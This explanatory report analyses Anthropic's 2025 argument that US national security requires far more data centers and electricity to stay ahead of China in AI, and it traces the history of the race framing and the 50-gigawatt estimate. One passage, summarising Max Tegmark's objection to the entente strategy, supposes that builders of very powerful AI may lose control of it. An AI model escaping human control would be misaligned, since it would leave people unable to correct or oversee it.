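# Anthropic's national-security case for expanding US computing power

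## The argument for building data centers as a security need

In 2025, Anthropic, the American AI company that develops the Claude models, asked the US government to issue permits faster, open federal land and speed up grid connections for very large data centers. It argued that national security requires democracies to stay ahead of China in AI, and that the United States cannot do so without far more computing power and the electricity to run it. Anthropic also makes money by selling access to the models that such data centers run. This raises the questions of whether its argument disguises commercial growth as a national duty and whether it has made people less willing to examine AI companies closely.

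Anthropic is one of a small group of frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI and Google that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They all depend on compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. Training feeds a model vast amounts of data until it picks up the patterns in them. Inference is running the finished model for users, as when Claude answers a question. Training and inference make different demands on the electric grid. *Build AI in America* (2025), the policy report at the center of Anthropic's case, explains that the largest training runs need an enormous amount of power at a single site because the chips work as one physically linked cluster. Companies can spread inference over many smaller data centers near their customers, which shortens the wait for an answer.

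The industry measures data centers by the power they can draw, now usually in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that an average American household uses about 29,000 watt-hours a day. At that rate, one gigawatt would supply roughly 830,000 homes. The first phase of a single Meta data center, due in early 2028, will have a capacity of 1.7 GW. AI worldwide drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, and Anthropic had said in 2025 that the United States alone would need at least 50 GW for AI within about three years.

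### The five claims

No Anthropic document sets the argument out step by step, but its parts recur in Amodei's essays and in the company's policy papers. The shortest version dates from July 2025, when Anthropic called energy "central to winning the AI race" and added that the country controlling the energy for frontier AI would shape innovation, economic competition and democratic values. Filled in, the argument has five claims:

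1. Advanced AI will decide which countries hold military and political power.
2. China will reach it first if the United States does not.
3. Compute decides who leads.
4. Power supply and permits limit how much compute the United States can build.
5. The government should therefore remove those limits.

Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* brings together the claims about power, China and compute. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to take millions of chips to build. If China got that many chips, he argued, the world would be "bipolar", with both the United States and China having such systems. China might then pull ahead by putting more talent and capital into military uses. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time, and they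 might make their lead last because AI can help build better AI.

The claim about compute rests on what researchers call scaling laws, the pattern that models get smoothly better as developers put more resources into training them. In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of a set of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. A new technique that doubles efficiency would lower the cost of the 40 percent model to $5 million. But Amodei argued that companies spend such savings on training smarter models, and that efficiency gains therefore do not reduce the demand for chips.

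That essay is about chips and export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Anthropic added electricity to the argument in the policy papers of March and July 2025, where its reasoning was mostly about time. It expected a gigawatt-scale data center to take up to two years to build, so a site meant to open by 2028 needed its approvals by 2026, and many of those approvals take years.

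### How each claim can fail

Each of these claims could be wrong even if the rest were right. Rhodium Group, a research firm, broke down the reasoning behind US AI policy in much the same way in early 2025. Separating the claims is useful because people often cite evidence for one as if it supported the whole argument.

Part of the argument is that AI will decide military and political power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the competition with China, says that a government could field a new military AI capability in weeks. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. His research on more than ten general-purpose technologies found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics.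 If AI follows that pattern, a country gains little from having the best model a year early. Ding allows that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. That is a large exception, because Amodei's idea of a lasting lead depends on AI doing so.

A lead may also not last. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that America's nuclear monopoly ended after four years. Anthropic concedes that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and prefers to call it a continuing contest, but it also insists that the time to secure an advantage is short.

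Anthropic's own account complicates the claim that China would otherwise get there first. By 2026 Anthropic was crediting Chinese labs with excellent researchers, plenty of data and abundant cheap energy, while saying that they had too little domestic compute to compete and too little money to pay for it. If so, the shortage of chips is a large part of what holds China back, and opening an American data center a year late would not by itself give China the lead. Anthropic would reply that Chinese firms get around the chip controls through smuggling and by using data centers abroad. There is also disagreement about what catching up would mean. Amodei thinks China could get more military use out of equally good models, while Ding's *ChinAI* essay points to China's weak record in adopting technology, with cloud computing about half as common among its businesses as among American ones.

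A country's total compute may be the wrong measure. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China has 15 percent of the world's AI compute and concentrates 10 percent of the world total in one national project, while the leading American project has 15 to 20 percent. America keeps a modest lead in that forecast, but a far smaller one than the two countries' totals would suggest. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so new data centers could increase the American total without advancing the frontier. The more familiar objection, that the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how to do without large amounts of compute, is weaker. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* treats DeepSeek's efficiency gains as a complement to more chips, since other developers would copy those gains to build bigger models.

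Analysts disagree most openly about electricity. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that power supply is the tightest limit on American compute. Ostrovsky thinks supply will "probably" keep up, because energy costs little compared with chips and a company that can pay for the chips can usually pay for the power. Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Works in Progress argues that the problem is not an energy shortage but interconnection, the process by which a utility approves and builds a link to the grid. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Money looks like less of an obstacle for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as its test case and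 found financing unlikely to be the immediate bottleneck. Connection delays are enough to support Anthropic's requests, since most of them concerned approvals and connections, but these delays are a narrower problem than a national power shortage and call for narrower remedies.

What the government should do depends on values as well as facts. Someone could accept all of Anthropic's claims about China, chips and the grid and still think that residents' say over their land and air is worth a delay. Ostrovsky notes that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in Memphis neighborhoods near an xAI data center after the company installed gas turbines. Others might want the public to get something in return, or prefer to build in allied countries. Anthropic (2025) makes a separate argument against building abroad, warning in its March submission to the White House that developers who moved overseas for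 cheap power could expose their models to theft or coercion by foreign governments. IFP, a think tank that favors faster building, makes a similar point about theft and adds an economic argument about capturing the value that AI systems create. The concern about theft would hold even if China were far behind, so it doesn't depend on several of the other claims. It supports building in America but has little bearing on how fast to build.

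The argument as a whole is a good deal less certain than each of its five claims seems on its own. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent. The claims are linked, so the true figure could be higher, and a government may reasonably act on a one-in-three chance when the stakes are this large.

### Why the words do not settle it

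The same data center can serve national security and bring in company revenue. Anthropic acknowledges this in its 2026 paper, which calls compute critical for deploying models in both "commercial and national security spheres." Brookings cites estimates that inference accounts for as much as 80 to 90 percent of the computing power that AI uses, and a large part of inference is work for paying customers. Anthropic would have wanted more data centers even if China had no AI industry, because it was short of capacity for those customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers were not keeping up with demand, which left paying customers with usage limits and outages. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

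None of this makes the security argument insincere. Anthropic counts the revenue and capital of American labs among the reasons for the American lead, and on that view, the country pays for the next model by serving customers. But this reasoning can turn almost any commercial expansion into a contribution to security, so that no amount of commercial use counts as evidence against the security argument.

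The change in Anthropic's labels between March and July is weak evidence that it added the security argument for energy later. Its March submission put government testing of AI models, export controls and the protection of labs from theft under national security, and energy under "Promoting American Prosperity." But the energy section already warned about lost technological leadership and hostile governments. In July, Anthropic opened its infrastructure report by calling the construction of AI in the United States "a national security and economic imperative."

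### What shielding from scrutiny could mean

People who say that the China argument shields AI companies from scrutiny may mean different things. The plainest is relief from environmental and local review, which Anthropic requested openly. It proposed putting data centers on federal land partly because projects there avoid state and local land-use permits. It also asked for faster reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they approve. To show this kind of shielding, one would need an order or rule that shortened or removed such a review, and a data center that benefited. But these reviews cover matters such as land, air and wildlife, not whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a company could win every exemption and still face strict tests of its models.

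Weaker or later AI safety rules would be more serious. The evidence would be a bill that lawmakers weakened, delayed or blocked, a record of them citing China as the reason, and Anthropic's position on the bill. That position needs separate treatment because Anthropic might support a safety rule while a rival or an official cites China against it. The company recognizes part of the danger, warning that in a close race governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei likewise told ChinaTalk that two evenly matched countries would both have good reason to keep pushing ahead. Their remedy is a bigger American lead. A critic can answer that talk of a race makes lawmakers hesitate whatever the real gap is. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* goes further, arguing that safety rules affect the race too little to matter. If that is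 right, it is a mistake for anyone to cite China against a safety bill.

Another possible effect of the security argument is softer public criticism. In his *ChinAI* essay, Ding accuses Anthropic of strategically deploying a state of emergency, but does not say that the company manufactured one. He adds that many of the people best qualified to criticize its paper on China now work for it or hope to. Evidence of softer criticism would be journalists, experts or campaigners who treated Anthropic's requests more gently than the same requests from other companies, or who dropped an objection after hearing the security case. Silence is poor evidence because some people are quiet because they agree, and the prospect of a job would keep others quiet even if Anthropic never mentioned China.

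### Two tests

Anthropic's requests and concessions are better evidence than its wording. One test is whether the company tied the relief it requested to safety conditions. For example, the government could lease federal land or grant priority on the grid only to developers that let outside experts test their most capable models. Safety scrutiny would then grow along with the buildout, and a company interested only in speed would have little reason to suggest such a condition. A separate request for model testing, in another chapter or letter, counts for less because the government can grant the permits and ignore the testing. However, agencies that manage land and power may lack the authority to set rules for AI models, so the lack of a condition would show only that Anthropic kept the two subjects separate, not that it opposed safety rules.

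The other test of Anthropic's sincerity is what it did when security and revenue conflicted. New data centers serve both, so a sincere company and a cynical one would both support them. Support for export controls is only partial evidence of sincerity, because the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and the lost sales fall mainly on chipmakers. Turning away a customer, giving up a contract or holding back a model is stronger evidence, especially where someone can estimate the lost revenue. Amodei's call in late 2026 for slower AI progress likewise has to be judged by what the slowdown cost Anthropic.

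## 2017–2024: how the race with China became a policy argument

People in Washington cited competition with China in AI policy debates well before Anthropic asked for data centers. Between 2017 and 2022 they used it to seek research money, lighter regulation, a bigger defense budget and limits on chip sales. Some of these requests would have enriched the companies that made them. But the chip limits reduced American companies' sales, so it is hard to treat the whole argument as a way for companies to make money.

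The policy argument about a race with China began in 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Americans had some grounds for reading the plan as a bid for leadership. It aimed to build "China's first-mover advantage" in AI, as quoted in the slides for the 2019 talk *AGI* by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge AI risk researcher who later became a prominent critic of the race framing. But a country could pursue leadership in AI through factories, surveillance or medicine without building the most capable model.

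### Money, regulation and defense contracts

Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies used the plan. Booz Allen, a defense contractor and consultancy, joined CSIS in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. As a contractor, Booz Allen stood to gain from government spending on such a contest, but the alarm it raised was general.

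In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Eight years later, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that they still saw no sign of a major Chinese investment in such a project.

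Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony is an early case of an executive citing China to argue against closer oversight of his own industry. The Facebook chief executive appeared after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the personal data of millions of users. According to Transformer, he warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors working under different rules.

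In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper called on technology companies to work with the military on AI. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI and data services to the armed forces, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period and that Scale received a $249 million deal in 2022. Both companies profited from the policy they recommended, but it is unclear how much their warnings about China affected the budget, since military planners had their own reasons to want AI.

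### The 2021 commission and the chip controls

The National Security Commission on AI gave these scattered appeals official standing. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and according to Transformer, many of its members were industry insiders. Its 2021 report called for more federal research funding, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Defense Department and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Most of these measures would direct public money to the technology industry, though the export controls would reduce sales for part of it.

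In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had prepared for the restrictions with a speech that autumn on the importance of advanced computing. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, further rules over the next two years aimed to cut Chinese companies off from the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD and Intel and to hold back China's own chip industry.

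Officials and policy researchers appear to have driven the export controls, though the controls also suited frontier labs. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the key work to several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, and at the White House science office. Nvidia, the company with the most to lose, has called export controls "misguided". The controls made compute the chief instrument of American policy toward Chinese AI. Anyone who accepted that China would fall behind for lack of chips had a reason to think the United States would pull ahead by installing more of them.

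Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, connects several of the institutions involved. It funded CSET, the research organization RAND, and a fellowship program that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Transformer reports that the foundation has close links with Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, and it supports the journalism center where the article's author is a resident. The article counts both the foundation's grantees and Anthropic among those who spread the race framing. These ties might be expected to soften that criticism, so they are not much of a reason to discount it.

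Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, appeals to the race with China had mostly concerned budgets, markets and weapons. Afterwards, the belief spread among Washington policy specialists that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. Two essays from 2024 turned these claims into a strategy.

### Amodei's entente

Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Most of the essay is about the good AI could do, but it also proposes an "entente strategy", an idea he credited to a RAND draft.

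Under the plan, a coalition of democracies tries to gain a clear advantage over its rivals in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by expanding its own AI quickly and keeping key chips away from them. The coalition then offers other countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for political change, which Transformer describes as conversion to liberal democracy. Countries that refuse face a military that AI has made superior to their own.

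Amodei hoped that democracies could turn this superiority into a "durable advantage" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good.

The offer to share benefits is the strategy's last step and depends on all the earlier ones. A rival will accept it only if it expects to stay behind. If it thinks the coalition's advantage is temporary, it has a reason to wait and keep building. Amadori and colleagues observe that the strategy's supporters rarely predict with confidence that the democracies will win, and present it as the way to improve the odds. That makes it hard to say how much compute would be enough, since a bigger lead always improves the odds a little more.

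Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, rejected the plan outright in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, writing that the only winners of an AGI race between the United States and China would be the machines. He objected to the assumption, behind every stage of the entente, that the people who build very powerful AI will stay in control of it. If they can't, a democratic coalition that scales quickly would only bring about the disaster sooner.

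After Amodei returned to the entente in a later essay, the left-wing magazine Current Affairs objected that steps one country considers defensive can look like aggression to another, which then arms itself in turn. It added that an autocratic government is not necessarily a threat beyond its borders. A supporter of the entente could reply that democracies can prefer not to depend on Beijing's restraint without assuming that China is aggressive. But denying chips to a rival could still set off the spiral the magazine described, because the rival is bound to notice.

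### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar buildout

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a longer and more urgent version in June 2024 under the title *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated that compute for AI was growing roughly threefold a year and that better algorithms added another threefold gain. Together these would multiply the effective resources behind the best models by about ten every year. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and that hundreds of millions of AGI systems could then do AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress, at least a 100,000-fold gain, into a year.

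This acceleration is why small leads matter so much in Aschenbrenner's argument. At the ordinary pace, a three-month lead in algorithms amounts to a factor of about 1.3. If five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress are spread evenly over one year, the same lead amounts to a factor of about 18. Aschenbrenner concluded that a lead of only months could be decisive, even against a nuclear-armed rival.

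Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy capacity to beat China. This put electricity at the center of the race argument about nine months before Anthropic's first policy paper on the subject. He also gave the government a larger role than Amodei did. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to become the country's most important national defense project. He warned that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security.

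Both writers end with an offer to the losing side. Aschenbrenner would make his once it was clear that the United States would win. China would get a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if it accepted safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. The Chinese government could keep its political system, so his offer asked less of Beijing than the entente does on Transformer's reading.

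He also argued that a healthy lead would make AI safer, because the leader could "cash in" part of it and use the time for safety work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find several gaps in this argument. China might attack before the United States finished. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator at home. The plan also depends on Washington caring about safety once it was ahead, but the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. This last gap is the most damaging to the safety argument, because a lead allows its holder to slow down but doesn't ensure that it will.

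Soon after the essay appeared, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. Transformer put its assets at more than $1.5 billion. The fund is weak evidence that he was insincere, because an investor who believed the essay would have done the same. Some observers also think his forecast that power would limit the buildout has held up. In the May 2026 blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach notes that lead times for large gas turbines had reached six years and that manufacturers' order books were full through 2027. Neither the fund nor the turbine backlog is evidence about Beijing's intentions.

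### Is China running the same race?

By the end of 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The recommendation came seven years after Altman's reported pitch about a Chinese project. It is most compelling if China is pursuing AGI with similar urgency.

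China's published policy mostly emphasizes the wide use of AI over the development of AGI. Transformer calls the AI+ Initiative the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI and finds no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI through existing industries, and its most urgent concerns are economic growth and an aging population. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that benefit countries through widespread use.

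Language adds to the confusion because the Chinese term that translators often render as AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI" and carries less of the American sense of a finish line. An issue of the High Capacity newsletter reposted on Personal Learnings notes that Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology at a Politburo study session in 2025 without mentioning AGI. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording cautious and uncommitted, but it also suggests that the idea has entered the document that sets China's national priorities for the rest of the decade.

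China's use of its chips is better evidence than the words it uses. To build AGI along American lines, a state project would have to gather the compute that Chinese companies now hold separately into one cluster, and Transformer reports no concerted government move to do so. Chinese spending is also much lower. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese labs, had raised around $2 billion from private funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This compares only two companies and leaves out what a giant such as Alibaba spends on its own models, but American companies were by then putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centers. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* places the United States ahead in large models and AI agents, and China ahead in AI for physical machines.

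The chip controls could have produced much of this evidence. A country that can't buy enough advanced chips has good reason to emphasize adoption and efficiency, whatever its leaders would prefer. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese labs with fewer chips and less capital. Supporters of export controls can take the same facts as proof that the controls work. That reading fits Anthropic's 2026 paper on China, which attributes Chinese labs' lag to a lack of compute.

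Several Chinese executives say openly that they want AGI, including the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, traced his company's thinking to a 2019 question about whether machines could be made to truly think. He was speaking at the AGI-Next event, which ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translated. Other prominent Chinese scientists share the goal but doubt the American approach. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, believes that AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

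China, then, has companies that seek AGI but a government that has not made it a national project. This distinction matters less to Amodei's argument than it might seem, because he worries about what the Chinese state could do with a powerful model, and the state could presumably use one that a private company had built for its own reasons.

Defenders of the race framing also reply that intentions can change quickly once everyone can see what the technology does. Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI this way. History gives the reply some support. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that Chinese AI policy has swung between growth and control since 2017, following the leadership's view of China's technological and economic position. DigiChina's *Forum* records that Xi's 2025 study session on AI was the Politburo's first since 2018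 and came soon after DeepSeek's impressive releases. When ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* staged a debate on the matter in April 2025, the skeptic had the stronger case, with the caveat that this was a snapshot. By July 2026, ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* was discussing Xi's biggest speech on AI so far, and one of its three scenarios for the future was full nationalization of Chinese AI.

China's intentions could change faster than its computing capacity. Beijing could order companies to pool the chips they already have, but it could not quickly add new ones while the export controls held. American conduct might also prompt China to race. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem intent on racing but might feel compelled to if the race story takes hold. The evidence up to mid-2026 therefore weakens claims of extreme urgency more than it weakens the case for wanting a lead.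 A government could reasonably want to stay ahead of a rival that might start racing later, but it would have a weaker case for treating each month of delay as helping a rival that is already racing.

### Studies of the rhetoric

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the boldest claim about where the race story came from in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter in a book published in 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the idea of China racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." The chapter analyzes the assumptions behind the race scenario, such as AI's ability to speed up AI research, and compares American rhetoric with what is known of Chinese aims. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes that China is already competing for lasting dominance, but in a passage that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, he calls it plausible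 that AI will reach a point where the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely.

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a follow-up study, *When the Chips Are Down*, with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer. The unpublished paper, from April 2026, traces how technology companies used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and weaker regulation. Much of Transformer's article relies on this work, so the two should count as one body of evidence.

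The article draws on testimony, advertisements, company submissions and interviews. For example, it finds that OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal. It also cites the use of the China argument in the campaign against SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. This evidence can show who made the argument and what they wanted, but their motives are harder to establish, and the article acknowledges that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. Its best evidence that the argument works is a remark by Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The remark is an insider's impression and doesn't identify a vote or rule that would have gone the other way without the China argument.

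The critics are also a smaller group than their number of publications suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh contributed to the chapter, the study and the Wire China article. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote *Against racing to AGI* and then a paper with Rendall that relies partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work. A separate literature review by He and Heeks (2025), *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, gives more weight to the state's role. They find that officials and policy pundits drive much of the "AI cold war" framing because they regard AI's military uses as vital to national security.

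By June 2026, cabinet members were describing AI as a race with China. A Brookings podcast that month played clips of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that China was "trailing substantially" in AI and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States could not lose the AI arms race. The host said the administration often used the race to explain its push for more energy production and fewer limits on AI companies.

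## January–July 2025: the 50-gigawatt estimate and the comparison with China

In January 2025 Amodei still made the case for American advantage almost entirely in terms of chips. Two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025) urged him to tighten export controls. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. He and Amodei wanted Washington to track shipments of AI hardware, to stop Chinese firms from using shell companies to set up data centers in countries that could still import advanced chips, and to keep the largest data centers in the United States and its closest partners. They mentioned power once, when they said that Trump's campaign proposals to build data centers faster through better energy infrastructure and lighter regulation would be "welcome steps".

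Amodei's essay on DeepSeek followed later that month, after the Chinese company's new model had helped push Nvidia's share price down about 17 percent. DeepSeek had reported a training cost of about $6 million, and many people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei replied that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling by perhaps a factor of four each year. Anthropic had trained a somewhat better model nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, so a cheaper and slightly weaker model was roughly in line with the trend. The $6 million also covered only a single training run. According to press reports, DeepSeek owned some 50,000 Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion, within a factor of two or three of what the large American developers had. Amodei argued that smugglers might move tens of thousands of chips but could hardly hide purchases of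 $10 billion or $100 billion.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that scarcity was pushing Chinese engineers to work more efficiently and might be speeding up China's progress. The two readings are partly compatible, since a shortage can lead engineers to improve their methods and still limit the size of what they build.

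In the essay, Amodei took American supply for granted, writing that several US companies would "definitely" have the millions of chips they needed. He did not mention electricity, though that many chips would need a great deal of it. In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, a study for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) calculated that one Nvidia H100, then the standard AI chip, needs about 1,389 watts, including its share of the servers and networking. Cooling and electrical losses add roughly a quarter. Three million such chips would therefore need about 5.2 GW, close to the figure Anthropic gave the White House in March.

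### The March submission

On March 6, Anthropic (2025) responded to a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for advice on an AI Action Plan. It recommended that the government learn to test powerful models, tighten export controls, help AI companies protect their models from theft, expand the energy supply, use AI throughout the federal agencies, and track AI's effects on the economy.

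Anthropic projected that by 2027 training one frontier model would take networked clusters of chips drawing about 5 GW, more than the 4 to 4.5 GW that the largest American nuclear plants reach. Several developers would each need that much for training, and more for inference, so Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts dedicated to the AI industry by 2027, though it did not show how it had arrived at that figure. It asked for faster permits and power-line approvals, the use of federal land, and some existing federal money.

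Anthropic cited news reports about data centers in the Middle East to support its warning that American developers might move abroad for cheap power. Few places abroad could have hosted a 5 GW training run. Patel and colleagues had expected the United Arab Emirates to have 330 megawatts of data center capacity by 2026, and put Saudi Arabia's plans at 530. The Gulf states have since become more serious competitors, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes them as using energy and capital to attract developers. But all the sites that Epoch AI names as recent record holders for computing capacity are in the United States. The federal government also acted on some of Anthropic's requests, so the lack of a mass move abroad doesn't show what would have happened without those actions.

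The document's first request, which was fairly detailed, was for government testing. Anthropic wanted the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, a small Commerce Department body that tested models by agreement with their developers. It also wanted federal standards staff and intelligence agencies to design national-security tests, with classified computers to run them on. As evidence of the need, Anthropic reported that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved in ways that could help with parts of biological weapons development. In Anthropic's tests, DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making such weapons, even when the questioner was clearly malicious.

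Anthropic said that developers, itself included, should have to run such tests if evidence showed critical risks, but that the government first needed the ability to gather that evidence. None of its energy requests depended on this testing. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic did propose conditions, such as requiring countries at high risk of chip smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. It proposed no comparable conditions on federal land or faster permits at home.

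### How Anthropic arrived at 50 gigawatts

The July 21 report, *Build AI in America*, supplied the arithmetic that the March submission lacked. Anthropic began with outside forecasts for 2028:

- SemiAnalysis expected AI to need about 80 GW worldwide, 56 GW of it in the United States. This counts only "critical IT" power, the capacity available to the computing equipment, and leaves out cooling.
- RAND expected 117 GW worldwide.
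- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, expected American data centers of every kind to operate at 74 to 132 GW, with AI taking the bulk.

The United States accounted for almost half of the world's data center power use, and half of RAND's figure is a little under 60 GW. Adding a quarter for cooling brings SemiAnalysis's American figure to 70 GW, and if AI took two-thirds of the Berkeley total, it would need between 49 and 88 GW. Anthropic's "at least 50" is therefore near the bottom of the range its own evidence supports. Anthropic could have defended a higher number, because the American share of AI computing is larger than the American share of data centers. SemiAnalysis's forecast implies 70 percent, and the Carnegie Endowment found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

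These forecasts deserve less trust than their agreement suggests. Anthropic quoted a leading 2023 forecast that put AI's global power needs in 2028 at 14 to 19 GW, so the expected total had risen at least sixfold in about two years. RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) extends the growth in chip production to project 68 GW for 2027 and 327 GW for 2030, an increase of about 70 percent a year. That projection holds only as long as chipmakers keep up the pace and customers keep buying.

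Anthropic also estimated the total by adding up companies' individual needs. It expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. It assumed "a handful" of American companies would need the same and put training demand at 20 to 25 GW, which implies four or five companies. Many experts expected inference to use at least as much power as training, so the total comes to 40 to 50 GW, possibly more. The match with the outside forecasts is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because both methods depend on what the same few companies planned to buy.

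The weakest step in the argument is treating this forecast of demand as a national requirement. Anthropic reasoned that the United States must keep pace with the growth of AI worldwide to stay at the frontier, and so must be ready to run 50 GW. But American companies account for much of that growth. If they all built more slowly, the world total would fall along with the American one, and the American share might barely change. How much compute the United States needs to stay ahead of China depends on how much China will have, and Anthropic derived its 50 GW without estimating that. The number is a reasonable guess at what the AI industry would use if nothing held it back, but it could be well above or below what security requires.

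Anthropic had also revised its figures since March, without explaining why.

| | March 6, 2025 | July 21, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National figure | 50 GW of additional power by 2027 | At least 50 GW in total by 2028 |
| One training run in 2027 | About 5 GW | 2 GW |
| One training run in 2028 | No figure | 5 GW |
| All frontier training | Tens of additional gigawatts within three years | 20–25 GW by 2028 |
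| Type of site | Networked clusters | A single data center |

The forecast now put the need about a year later, and the national figure now included capacity that already existed. Anthropic's security language about energy grew stronger as the forecast became more modest, which makes it harder to argue that new estimates drove the change in language.

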